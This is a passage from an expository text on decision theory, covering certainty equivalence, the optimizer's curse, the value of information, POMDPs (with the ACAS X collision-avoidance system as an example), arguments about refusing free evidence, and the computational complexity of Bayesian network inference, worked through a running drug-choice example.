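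The best forecasting system for a user also depends on what their precautions cost, not just on meteorological accuracy. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* compares a physics-based system with one that uses AI. In some southern European cities, the physics-based system is better at detecting extremes, so it is worth more to users whose precautions are cheap, while the AI system raises fewer false alarms, so it is worth more to users whose precautions are expensive.

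### When a best guess is enough

Sometimes an agent can replace an uncertain quantity with a single number and lose nothing. Suppose Jill has to choose the dose of another drug, and John needs either 40 or 60 units, with equal probability. If the harm is the square of the error, the expected loss from dose $d$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(d-40)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(d-60)^2 = (d-50)^2 + 100.$$

The best dose is 50, the mean of the two. Like drug A, it is certain not to be the ideal choice, but it is off by only 10 either way, for an expected loss of 100. A dose of 40 or 60 would be right half the time and off by 20 otherwise, for an expected loss of 200.

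*Certainty equivalence* (2024) proves the general result in a few lines. If $W$ is the dose John needs, then

$$E[(d-W)^2] = (d - E[W])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(W).$$

The variance lowers expected utility by the same amount whatever dose Jill chooses. She therefore needs only the mean to choose a dose, and she should also give 50 to a patient who is equally likely to need 49 or 51.

The economists Herbert Simon and Henri Theil extended this idea to plans with many steps. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, shows that under certain conditions the best first action is the same as if every uncertain quantity were sure to equal its mean. The standard conditions are a linear model, a quadratic loss and random disturbances that add to the result. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* explains that forecasting and optimizing are completely separable in such problems. One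 person can forecast without knowing the goals, and another can work out the best response to a forecast without knowing how reliable it is. In QuantEcon's numerical check, the expected loss grows in proportion to the variance of the noise, but the decision rule stays the same.

Now suppose each unit of overdose costs nine times as much as a unit of underdose, and losses are proportional to the size of the error. For a dose between 40 and 60, the expected loss is

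$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 9(d-40) + \tfrac{1}{2}(60-d) = 4d - 150.$$

The expected loss increases with $d$, so the best dose is 40, with an expected loss of 10. The mean dose of 50 would have an expected loss of 50, five times as much.

The threshold rule reaches the same answer by considering one unit at a time. An extra unit raises utility by 1 if John needs it and lowers it by 9 if he doesn't, so Jill should add it only if the probability that he needs it is above 0.9. He certainly needs the first 40 units, but the chance that he needs the next 20 is only 0.5, so Jill should stop at 40. Retailers use this method to decide how much stock to order. In an exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare, a shop loses \$15 on each Christmas ornament it doesn't sell in time and forgoes \$25 on each one it could have sold but didn't order. It should keep adding ornaments until the chance of selling the next one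 falls below $15/(15+25) = 0.375$.

So the right single guess depends on the loss. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) lists the main cases:

| Loss | Best single guess |
|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean |
| Size of the error | Median |
| Same loss for any error, however small | Most probable value |
| Overestimates and underestimates cost different amounts per unit | A quantile set by the two costs |

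Jill's dose of 40 is the 10% quantile, because underdosing accounts for one tenth of the combined loss per unit. Acting on the most probable state makes sense if all mistakes are equally bad, which is typically unrealistic, according to the paper. Acting on the most probable state would also be enough for Jill if A were out of stock.

Even with a squared loss, the mean isn't enough if the agent is unsure how strongly her action works. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) cites the economist William Brainard's 1967 result that a policymaker in this position should respond less than she would if the effect were sure to equal its mean. Suppose Jill wants to raise the level of some hormone by 50, and each unit of a drug raises it by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The best dose is 40, which would miss the target by 30 or by 10, for an expected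 squared error of 500. A dose of 50, which would be right if the effect were sure to equal its mean of 1, would miss by 25 either way, for an expected squared error of 625. The smaller dose does better because uncertainty about the drug's total effect grows with the dose.

In some problems, an agent can replace uncertain effects with their means. *Semilinear Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows this for a class of problems in which the optimal cost is linear in the state. More generally, if the utility of each action is a linear function of the unknown quantity, each action's expected utility equals its utility at the quantity's mean.

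*Certainty equivalence* proves that if the loss is the distance between the action and the unknown quantity, an agent who treats the quantity as equal to its mean has an expected loss at most three times the lowest possible. Her expected loss can come very close to that limit. Suppose she must choose −1 or 1, and the quantity is −1 with probability 0.99 and 99 with probability 0.01. Its mean is 0, so the two actions look equally good to her. But −1 has an expected loss of 1, while 1 has an expected loss of 2.96. The limit doesn't apply when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other, as the dose example shows.

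### The optimizer's curse

All these calculations assume that the agent gets the expected utilities right. In a complicated problem she can only estimate them, and picking the option with the highest estimate creates a bias. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this bias. Its simplest example has three options, each with a true value of exactly 0. Each estimate is unbiased, with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so an agent who chooses that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With ten options, the highest estimate is 1.54 on average.

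Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that the bias can never favor the agent. Let $i$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option that is truly best. Write $V$ for estimates and $\mu$ for true values. Then $V_i \ge V_j$ and $\mu_i \le \mu_j$, so

$$V_i - \mu_i \ge V_j - \mu_j.$$

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate for $j$ is unbiased. The left-hand side, which is the agent's disappointment, must therefore average at least zero.

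The bias shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the value of the option it picks by 0.54 on average. The original paper reported an average overestimate of 0.22, which Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) attributed to an error in their simulation.

The bias also depends on how the errors are related. Suppose A is out of stock and John is equally likely to have either variant, but Jill's estimate of the probability of one variant is either 0.45 or 0.55, with equal chance. Drugs B and C are both worth 0, and her estimate for each is equally likely to be 10 or −10. She overestimates one whenever she underestimates the other, so the higher estimate is always 10. If the two errors were independent, the higher estimate would average 5. If they always went in the same direction,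 it would average 0. Smith and Winkler expect errors in practice to be positively correlated, because analysts often use the same assumptions to evaluate every option.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the agent may well be choosing correctly, even though she overestimates how good her choice will turn out to be. If every estimate is equally noisy and she has no other reason to favor one option, the option with the highest estimate is still her best choice, but she shouldn't plan on getting the full estimated amount.

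Smith and Winkler's solution is to treat the estimates as data and apply Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent's prior for an option's true value is normal with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the estimate $V$ has an error variance of $\sigma^2$. If the options are independent, the posterior mean is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}(V - m).$$

The noisier the estimate, the closer the posterior mean is to the prior mean. For example, if the prior has mean 0 and the prior and noise variances are both 1, the agent should halve every estimate. With three options, the highest estimate then averages 1.20, and the option it belongs to is worth 0.60 on average, which matches the halved estimate. If she is sure beforehand that all the options are worth 0, as they are in Smith and Winkler's example, then $\tau^2 = 0$ and she should ignore the estimates.

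The posterior mean has no such bias because it already accounts for all the estimates. The agent's choice depends only on those estimates, so an option's ranking highest gives her no further information about it. Jill's calculation works the same way. Her registry provides the prior, and B would be worth 80 on average across all patients with one result of 1.

The correction can also change which option looks best when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. The first label reads 50 and has almost no error. The other nine are each off by the difference between the rolls of two twenty-sided dice, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of those nine, so the first box is the best choice even though another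 is labeled 60.

An agent could have worked out most of this from the labels. The nine noisy labels average about 48.6 and have a variance of about 72. The dice alone would produce a variance of about 67, so the real contents probably differ very little. Using 48.6 as the prior mean and the remaining 5 as the prior variance reduces the estimate of 60 to about 49, so she should take the box labeled 50. Nine labels are too few to estimate the prior precisely, but enough to show that a label of 60 is unreliable.

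Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian solution because the agent may have no idea where to get the prior. He suggests that she instead decide on the lowest value she would accept and choose the option that would still reach it under the largest errors. This avoids the need for a prior, but her choice then depends heavily on that value. If she needs 45 coins, she should take the accurate box, but if she needs 55, that box is useless to her and she should gamble on the one labeled 60.

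### When the variant is uncertain and the drugs are chancy

Pauker and Kassirer's threshold allows for doubt about the diagnosis but not for the chance that the treatment fails. Felder and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, add that second risk. Jill faces both if the drug that matches John's variant cures him with probability 0.97 and kills him otherwise. The inner sum for B is now 94 if he has variant 1 and still −100 if he has variant 2, so B is worth

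$$94p - 100(1-p) = 194p - 100.$$

This exceeds 90 only when $p$ is above about 0.979, which is odds of about 47 to 1. After one result of 1, B is worth 74.6 and Jill should prescribe A. After two, B is worth 91.6 and she should switch. But if there is also a 10% chance that the lab used a single sample for both tests, her odds are only 43 to 1 and B is worth 89.6, so she should stay with A. Neither the 3% failure rate alone nor the doubt about the lab alone would change her choice.

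With independent tests, the four combinations of known or uncertain variant and deterministic or chancy drugs come out as follows:

| Data about the variant | Drugs | Inputs Jill needs | Choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain (variant 1) | Deterministic | The outcome of each drug, and which outcome is best | B | 100 |
| Certain (variant 1) | Chancy | The probability of each outcome under each drug, and the sizes of the utilities | B | 94 |
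| Uncertain | Deterministic | The posterior, the outcome of each drug for each variant, and the sizes of the utilities | A after one result of 1; B after two | 90 after one; 97.6 after two |
| Uncertain | Chancy | The posterior, the probability of each outcome for each drug and variant, and the sizes of the utilities | A after one result of 1; B after two | 90 after one; 91.6 after two |

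## Deciding whether to get more data first

Whether data are worth getting depends on what the agent would do with them. Jill would prescribe drug A without a test, and she would still prescribe it after a single test, whatever the result. She therefore has no reason to order a test if she can have only one.

The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after seeing the data, minus the expected utility of choosing without them. If Jill could learn John's variant for certain, she would always prescribe the drug that cures him and get 100, whereas A gets her 90. Perfect knowledge of the variant is therefore worth 10, and imperfect testing can't be worth more. If the matching drug also killed 3% of patients, perfect knowledge would be worth only 4, because the best drug would then be worth 94.

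Ordering two independent tests together is worth 6.2. Each entry in the table below is the probability of a pair of results multiplied by the drug's expected utility after those results, so each row adds up to the drug's expected utility without any test.

| | Both results 1 (0.41) | One of each (0.18) | Both results 2 (0.41) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 36.9 | 16.2 | 36.9 | 90 |
| Drug B | 40 | 0 | −40 | 0 |
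| Drug C | −40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Without the tests, Jill has to pick one row, and the best total is 90. With them, she can pick the best entry in each column, which gives $40 + 16.2 + 40 = 96.2$. She should order the pair if the disutility of testing is less than 6.2 units.

Among a thousand patients, this policy would give about 810 a full cure and 180 a partial one, and it would kill 10. If Jill gave everyone A, nobody would die. The tests look worthwhile only because a utility of −100 gives death so little weight. At −99,900, Jill would need five agreeing results before prescribing B, so two tests would be worth nothing.

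### Why free data can't lower expected utility

The comparison of rows and columns works for any decision. For an action $a$ and a result $e$, let

$$g(a,e) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(e \mid s)\,u(a,s)$$

be the entry in the table. An agent who chooses without the data gets the highest row total. If she sees $e$ first and updates by Bayes' rule, action $a$ has an expected utility of $g(a,e)/P(e)$, so she takes the action with the largest entry in that column. Averaged over the results, she gets the sum of the column maximums, and

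$$\sum_e \max_a g(a,e) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_e g(a,e),$$

because the action she would have taken without the data is still available in every column. The two sides are equal only if some single action is best after every result she might see. A's column entries would be the largest throughout if Jill had only one test.

The statistician I. J. Good published this proof in 1967 to answer a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything the bettor knows. Ayer asked why the bettor should use the second probability when both are correct relative to their evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces Good's kind of answer back to an unpublished two-page note by Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a proof in Savage's 1954 book.

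Good believed he had also shown that agents should use all the evidence they already have, since looking something up in one's records is itself an observation. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) think this treats two principles as one. They think only the advice to seek free new evidence follows from maximizing expected utility, while using the evidence one already has is part of setting up the problem correctly.

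A graph of the expected utility of Jill's best drug against $p$, her probability for variant 1, also shows why one test is worthless to her and two are not. The graph is flat at 90 from $p = 0.05$ to $p = 0.95$ and rises to 100 at both ends. A test can move her probability up or down, but the average over the possible results equals its current value. One test takes her from 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.9, where the graph is still flat. Two tests can take her to 0.012 or 0.988, where it is higher. Because the graph is convex, spreading $p$ out can't lower her average expected utility.

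Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* that this argument also covers data like the smudged report, where the agent doesn't learn anything for certain. She only has to trust the process that will change her mind, which means that her current credence in a claim, given that she will end up with credence $x$ in it, should be $x$. Ulysses doesn't trust the Sirens in this way. He expects their song to convince him that the rocks are harmless, but he doesn't think the rocks will be harmless if it does, so he is right to have himself tied to the mast.

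The proof also requires that looking not change the facts. It does change them in an Abbott and Costello film that Skyrms describes, where Costello makes sure a match is dry by lighting it. The agent must be certain that she will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. The information must also be free in every sense. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, rule out losing money, time or opportunities to get it. A friend who offers to reveal the end of a novel isn't offering free information, because knowing the end spoils the book.

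Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only expected utility. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7. If she learns that it isn't raining, the expected value of going out rises to 10, so she goes. But if it is windy, she gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have had by staying in, even though what she learned was true. For Jill, the equivalent bad luck is two wrong results in a row, which has a probability of 1%.

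### When one source beats another

Suppose Jill can choose between her usual test and one that is right only 80% of the time. She should never prefer the weaker test at the same price, because she can turn the stronger test into it. If she reverses each result of the 90% test with probability 0.125, the result she ends up with is right with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.875 + 0.1 \times 0.125 = 0.8.$$

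The 90% test is at least as useful to her as the 80% test, because she could reproduce the 80% test's accuracy by randomly changing some of the 90% test's results, or use the results unchanged.

Call a source $Y$ a garbling of a source $X$ if someone who saw only the result from $X$ could add random noise to it and reproduce the probabilities of $Y$'s results in every state. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951 that $X$ is at least as valuable as $Y$ in every decision problem, whatever the prior, actions and utilities, if and only if $Y$ is a garbling of $X$. One direction follows from the scrambling argument, since an agent with $X$ can add the noise and then act as it would have with $Y$. The harder direction shows that if $Y$ is not a garbling of $X$, there is some decision for which an agent would rather have $Y$.

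For most pairs of sources, neither is worth more in every decision, so an agent can't choose between them by accuracy alone. For example, a test might identify the variant with certainty 30% of the time and otherwise be inconclusive. If Jill guessed the variant from this test, she would be right only 65% of the time, compared with 90% for her usual test. But the new test is worth 3 to her, because it gives her a 30% chance of gaining 10, while a single usual test is worth nothing. If A is out of stock, so that she can expect 0 without data, the usual test is worth 80 and the new one only 30.

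### Why the values don't add up

One test is worth 0 but two are worth 6.2, so the values of separate tests can't simply be added. Three tests are worth 7.1 and four are worth about 8.8, so the fourth adds more than the third. With three tests, Jill leaves A only if all three agree. The third result sometimes stops her from acting on two wrong ones, but it also sometimes stops her from choosing a cure. With four tests, she can act on three results even if the other one disagrees.

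Two pieces of data can also be worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Two perfect tests are worth 10 each on their own, but once Jill has the result of one, she learns nothing from the other, so the pair is also worth 10.

In general, the value of two pieces of data equals the value of the first plus the expected value of the second once the agent has seen the first. After one result, Jill's probability for the variant it indicates is 0.9, and another test is then worth 6.2. The total doesn't depend on the order in which she sees the results, but it does depend on what they have in common. If there is a 10% chance that the lab used one sample for both tests, the pair is worth 4.6, and if she is sure that it did, nothing.

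### Ordering tests one at a time

Suppose each test lowers Jill's utility by 2. If she orders two together, her expected utility is $96.2 - 4 = 92.2$, which is more than the 90 she gets from A without testing. She can do better by waiting for each result before deciding whether to order another test.

The standard model for a series of choices like this is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the world is in some state $s$ that the agent can't see. She takes an action $a$ and receives utility $u(a,s)$. The world then moves to a state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and she makes an observation $o$ with probability $P(o \mid s', a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

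The agent's whole history of actions and observations could matter to what she should do next, and it keeps growing. Fortunately, she can replace it with her belief state $b$, which gives the current probability of each hidden state. After each step she updates it by predicting how the state has changed and then applying Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s', a)\sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\,b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}.$$

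Jill should act the same way after any two histories that lead to the same belief state, because they leave her with the same prospects. Her variant never changes, so she updates by Bayes' rule, and only the difference between the number of results favoring each variant matters.

The value $V(b)$ of a belief state is the expected utility of acting as well as possible from there on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

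$$V(b) = \max_a \Big[\sum_s b(s)\,u(a,s) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b, a)\,V(b')\Big],$$

where $b'$ is the belief state after action $a$ and observation $o$, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later utility. The first sum is what the agent expects to get immediately. The second is what she expects to get later, and it includes everything the action might teach her. The value of information therefore needs no separate term. Solving the equation can be very hard in large problems, but for Jill it takes a few lines.

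Her options are to prescribe a drug, which ends the problem, or to pay 2 for another test. Take $\gamma = 1$, and let $V_k$ be her value when one variant leads by $k$ results. With a lead of two she should stop and prescribe the matching drug, so $V_2 = 97.56$. With a lead of one, the next result extends the lead with probability 0.82 and wipes it out with probability 0.18. With no lead, any result creates a lead of one. So

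$$V_1 = -2 + 0.82\,V_2 + 0.18\,V_0, \qquad V_0 = -2 + V_1.$$

The solution is $V_0 \approx 92.7$ and $V_1 \approx 94.7$. Jill should keep testing until one variant leads by two, which takes about 2.4 tests on average. She should stop there because another test would raise her expected utility by only about 1.6, which is less than its cost.

A doctor who looks only one step ahead would never start testing. She compares prescribing A now, worth 90, with paying for one test and then prescribing, worth 88, so she prescribes A and misses the extra 2.7 she could gain by planning further ahead. If she got a first result for free, she would pay for the second test, which is worth 6.2 at that point. But she won't pay for the first, because its only value is in making the second useful.

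In many series of decisions, the agent also learns from actions she takes for other reasons. Halpern and colleagues consider an agent who is unsure of the causal model, and they define an action as an intervention together with a set of variables to observe. Their agent may choose an intervention partly to learn about the mechanisms. Jill already knows the mechanisms in her model, so she can learn only facts about John.

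### Assuming that the facts will reveal themselves

Exact solutions are often too hard to compute, so engineers use shortcuts. A popular one assumes that the agent will be able to see the state from the next step on. It calculates the value of each action in each state under that assumption, averages those values over the current belief state, and picks the action with the highest average.

This removes any reason to gather data. Suppose Jill could also let John wait a day, which would lower utility by 1 and teach her nothing. The shortcut gives waiting a value of 99, because it assumes that she will know the variant tomorrow and can then get 100. Testing scores 98 on the same assumption, and A scores 90, so she waits. Her beliefs are the same the next day, so she waits again, and she never treats John's itch.

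If she couldn't wait, she would test under the shortcut, but only because testing delays the decision, which is a bad reason to test. She would keep testing until the lead reached three instead of two, and would expect about 92.2, which is better than never testing.

The shortcut works much better when data arrive regardless of what the agent does. The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X relies on this. MIT Lincoln Laboratory did much of the work on it for the US Federal Aviation Administration, as a successor to TCAS, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

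In the main version of ACAS X for airliners, the state includes the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time until they are closest horizontally and any instruction already in force. Pilots may respond late and the other aircraft may maneuver, so the mechanisms are probabilistic. The sensors are also imperfect. Replies from the other aircraft's transponder arrive about once a second, with its altitude rounded to the nearest 25 or 100 feet, and the system measures the direction to that aircraft only roughly. It can also use the satellite-navigation positions that aircraft broadcast.

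The designers gave a very large penalty to a near collision, which they defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and much smaller penalties to issuing an alert and to strengthening or reversing an instruction. A computer worked backward from the moment of closest approach and stored the expected penalty for each instruction in each state in a table. In flight, the system averages the table's entries over its belief state and selects the instruction with the lowest expected penalty.

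That average treats the state as known from the next step on. But the system has little need to act in order to learn, because the transponder keeps replying whether the pilot climbs, descends or does nothing. Jill, by contrast, gets no results unless she orders a test.

In the developers' simulations of aircraft encounters, based on radar recordings of real traffic, ACAS X had fewer near collisions and issued fewer alerts than TCAS. Changing only the alert threshold would normally reduce one but increase the other. Reducing both takes a better model or better use of the data.

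### Data the agent can't read properly

Wheeler describes Bayesian "lore" that whenever free information seems harmful, the act of learning it has a hidden downside. This explains the spoiled novel, but some of the other cases are harder to explain this way.

Pettigrew imagines a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. A bet on it wins 3 if it is teal and loses 2 otherwise, so its expected value is −1/3 and the agent should decline. She can first ask the owner about the color, and he answers "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. If she merely rules out the color he leaves out, she gives teal a probability of 1/2 after either answer and always takes the bet, which leaves her worse off on average than if she hadn't asked.

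Naive contestants make this mistake in the Monty Hall problem. An agent who knows the owner's habits should realize that "teal or ochre" means ochre, and bet only when she hears "rose or teal". If she does this, asking raises her expected utility from 0 to 1/3.

Ahmed and Salow describe an agent who can't correct herself like this. A clock has one hand and 60 unmarked positions, and with a quick glance the agent can tell the hand's position to within one either way. If it points to 53, she learns only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident that the position is even, although it is odd. Suppose she can buy a bet on "even" or on "odd" for 60 cents, and a winning bet pays a dollar. She will buy the losing bet whenever she looks first, but would buy neither without looking.

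She could avoid the problem if she knew exactly what her evidence was, because only position 53 produces the evidence "52, 53 or 54". Ahmed and Salow argue that she may not learn this from a glance. Some may object that people always know what their evidence is, but Ahmed and Salow reply that a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on such a debatable claim about perception. The example also depends on how she spreads her confidence. If she gave the middle position a probability of 0.8, she would buy the winning bet. The example shows a real gap in the theorem, but a doctor can usually tell what result is printed on a lab report.

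### Refusing to look in Newcomb's problem

Evidential decision theorists can refuse free data even when they can interpret them perfectly. In Skyrms's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is just as reliable about people who get this offer. Once she has looked, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, because her choice then affects only whether she gets the extra \$1,000. Looking is therefore evidence that the opaque box is empty. With the 99% predictor, she expects \$11,000 if she looks and \$990,000 if she doesn't, so she would pay up to \$979,000 to avoid looking.

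Causal decision theorists have no such reason to refuse free data, and Skyrms shows that Good's theorem holds for their theory. Pettigrew reports a stronger result by Michael Nielsen. Among theories that evaluate an act by the probabilities the agent would have on the supposition that she performs it, those on which free data always has value are exactly a family of causal theories. Whether this counts against the evidential view depends on the earlier dispute. Its defenders can point out that here too, the people who refuse to look end up rich.

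### Agents who give extra weight to bad outcomes

Some philosophers think a rational agent may care about risk in ways that expected utility doesn't allow. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, the agent starts from an action's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability instead of the probability itself. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) explains why such an agent may turn down free evidence.

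The drug example shows how. Suppose Jill is very cautious and replaces each probability $x$ of doing at least so well with $x^4$. After two agreeing results, the matching drug is worth

$$-100 + 200 \times (81/82)^4 \approx 90.4,$$

so she would prescribe it instead of A. But before the tests, she has a 99% chance of at least a partial cure and an 81% chance of a full one if she follows this policy, which makes it worth

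$$-100 + 190 \times 0.99^4 + 10 \times 0.81^4 \approx 86.8.$$

A is worth 90 for certain, so Jill refuses the tests, and would do so even if they came with a bonus of 3. She knows that after seeing the results she might want to take a gamble that she now thinks is a bad idea. Before the tests, she gives the 81% chance of a full cure a weight of only 43%, but once the results agree, she gives the 98.8% chance of a full cure a weight of 95%.

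Buchak argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that evidence always carries some risk of being misleading, and that the possible gains don't always make up for this risk, although they always do for an agent who maximizes expected utility.

One reply is that Jill could accept the tests and resolve to prescribe A whatever the results. Philosophers call this "resolute choice". It makes free evidence harmless, but as Campbell-Moore and Salow note, it does so "somewhat trivially", since she can always plan to ignore what she learns. It also requires her to prescribe a drug she no longer thinks is best.

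Buchak suggested another reply: avoiding the evidence might be a sensible way to pursue one's goals but still a failure to pursue the truth. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this reply also fails. If an agent may weigh risks to John's health in this way, she may weigh risks to the accuracy of her beliefs similarly, and she can then have good reason to avoid evidence even if she cares only about accuracy. They leave open whether to give up the risk-weighted theory or accept that avoiding evidence can be reasonable.

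### Agents without exact probabilities

An agent with little information may have a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Bradley and Steele show how this can make free evidence look bad. Two urns hold ten marbles each, ten black and ten white in total, but the agent has no idea how the colors are divided between the urns. Someone will toss a fair coin to pick an urn, then draw a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

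The overall probability of black is exactly 0.5, so the bet is worth 1 and she should take it. Now suppose she first learns which urn the marble will come from. Whichever urn it is, it could be all black or all white, so her probability for black widens to the range from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. If her rule is to choose the option with the best worst-case expected utility, she now declines the bet and gets 0. She can predict this, so she would give up anything up to 1 to avoid learning which urn it is.

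This is a strange thing to pay for, because the name of the urn gives her no reason to favor black or white, and a sensible person could just ignore it. Bradley and Steele blame the worst-case rule. They defend a more permissive rule, which rules out an option only if some other option is better on every probability in the range. Under their version, paying to avoid free evidence is sometimes allowed but never required.

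Molinari (2023) offers a different defense in *Trust the Evidence*. He argues that valuing evidence can mean treating one's better-informed self as an expert, and proves that agents with imprecise probabilities do this in a sense he defines. That may show that they respect evidence, but they can still pay to avoid it. An agent with a registry as good as Jill's doesn't have this problem, because she has a single prior.

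### Other people who react to what the agent knows

Information can also harm whoever gets it when other people change their behavior because of it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives the example of two firms that make the same product. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production costs nothing. If they choose their outputs at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm instead sees its rival's output before choosing its own, and the rival knows this, the rival makes 6 units. The better-informed firm's best response is to make only 3, so it earns 9 and its rival earns 18.

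Extra information can even leave every player worse off. In a game from *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020), two players guess a color. They get \$2 each if they make the same guess, and otherwise the one who is right gets \$6 and the other gets nothing. Suppose there are two equally likely colors and the players guess aloud in turn. If neither knows the color, the second player should pick whichever color the first did not, and each can expect \$3. If they both see the color first, they both name it and get \$2 each.

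In these examples, the firm loses money because its rival knows it will be watched, not because of the information itself. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that the usual comparison is between two different games. He argues that if both situations are analyzed as parts of one larger game, a player who alone gains information can't end up worse off. If the firm could spy on its rival in secret, it would see an output of 4, make 4 itself and earn 16 as before. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, extra information can't hurt the player who gets it, even if the opponent knows about it.

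## How hard the calculation is

Jill's calculation fits on a page because her model has only four variables. In a larger model, an agent can know every mechanism and still be unable to work out what they imply together.

Suppose a model has 30 yes-or-no variables, and each depends directly on at most two others. At most 120 numbers, four for each variable, specify the whole model. But they determine a probability for each of the $2^{30}$ combinations of values, about a billion. A computer could still list all the combinations and add up the relevant probabilities. With 60 variables, a computer that handled a billion combinations a second would need more than 36 years.

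### Eliminating one variable at a time

A much faster method often exists. Suppose the lab's result reaches Jill through 28 clerks, each of whom copies the previous clerk's note and gets it wrong 1% of the time. The graph is a chain of 30 variables: the variant, the test result and the 28 copies. The last copy reads 1, and Jill wants to know how likely that is if John has variant 1. The slow method adds up the probabilities of all $2^{28}$ combinations of the test result and the first 27 copies.

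Instead, she can work along the chain. If John has variant 1, the test gives result 1 with probability 0.9, so the first copy reads 1 with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.892.$$

She can now forget the test result, because it affects the second copy only through the first. The same step gives 0.884 for the second copy, and repeating it gives 0.727 for the last. By symmetry, the last copy reads 1 with probability 0.273 if John has variant 2. With an even prior, her posterior for variant 1 is 0.727, and she should prescribe A.

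This method is called variable elimination. For a chain $x_1 \to x_2 \to \dots \to x_n$, it moves each sum as far inward as possible:

$$P(x_n) = \sum_{x_{n-1}} P(x_n \mid x_{n-1}) \cdots \sum_{x_2} P(x_3 \mid x_2) \sum_{x_1} P(x_2 \mid x_1)\,P(x_1).$$

If each variable has $v$ possible values, the innermost sum produces a table with $v$ entries, each of which takes $v$ multiplications. The whole calculation takes about $nv^2$ steps for a chain of $n$ variables. Doubling the length of the chain therefore doubles the work, even though it squares the number of combinations of values.

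### Treewidth

The order of elimination can matter a great deal. Suppose Jill is planning 29 separate tests of John's variant. If she eliminates the variant first, she needs a table covering every combination of the 29 results, which has over 500 million entries. If she eliminates the results first, one at a time, she never needs a table with more than four entries.

Some graphs have no good order. Treewidth measures how large the tables must get under the best order. The definition in Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag's *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* starts by linking every pair of variables that directly affect the same variable and ignoring the directions of the arrows. It then adds links until every loop of more than three variables has a link between two variables that aren't neighbours in the loop. Each choice of added links gives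 a width, which is one less than the size of the largest group of variables that are all linked to one another. The treewidth is the smallest possible width.

A chain and Jill's graph with 29 tests both have a treewidth of 1. A ten-by-ten grid, with each variable linked to its neighbors, has a treewidth of 10. For yes-or-no variables and treewidth $w$, the largest table has $2^{w+1}$ entries. According to *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022), the total time for either observing or intervening is at most proportional to the number of variables times an exponential function of the treewidth. Setting a variable only removes arrows, so it can't raise the treewidth.

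### Models that encode puzzles

For graphs with high treewidth, there is strong evidence that no method is fast in every case. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have efficient algorithms. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can efficiently check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, in which case no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm.

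Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_5$". In the corresponding network, a fair coin sets each $x_i$, each clause has a variable that records whether it holds, and a final variable is true if all the clauses hold. This network is easy to write down, but the final variable has a positive probability of being true only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution. That probability is the number of solutions divided by $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of variables $x_i$. Dan Roth showed in 1996 that exact inference is, in general, as hard as counting solutions.

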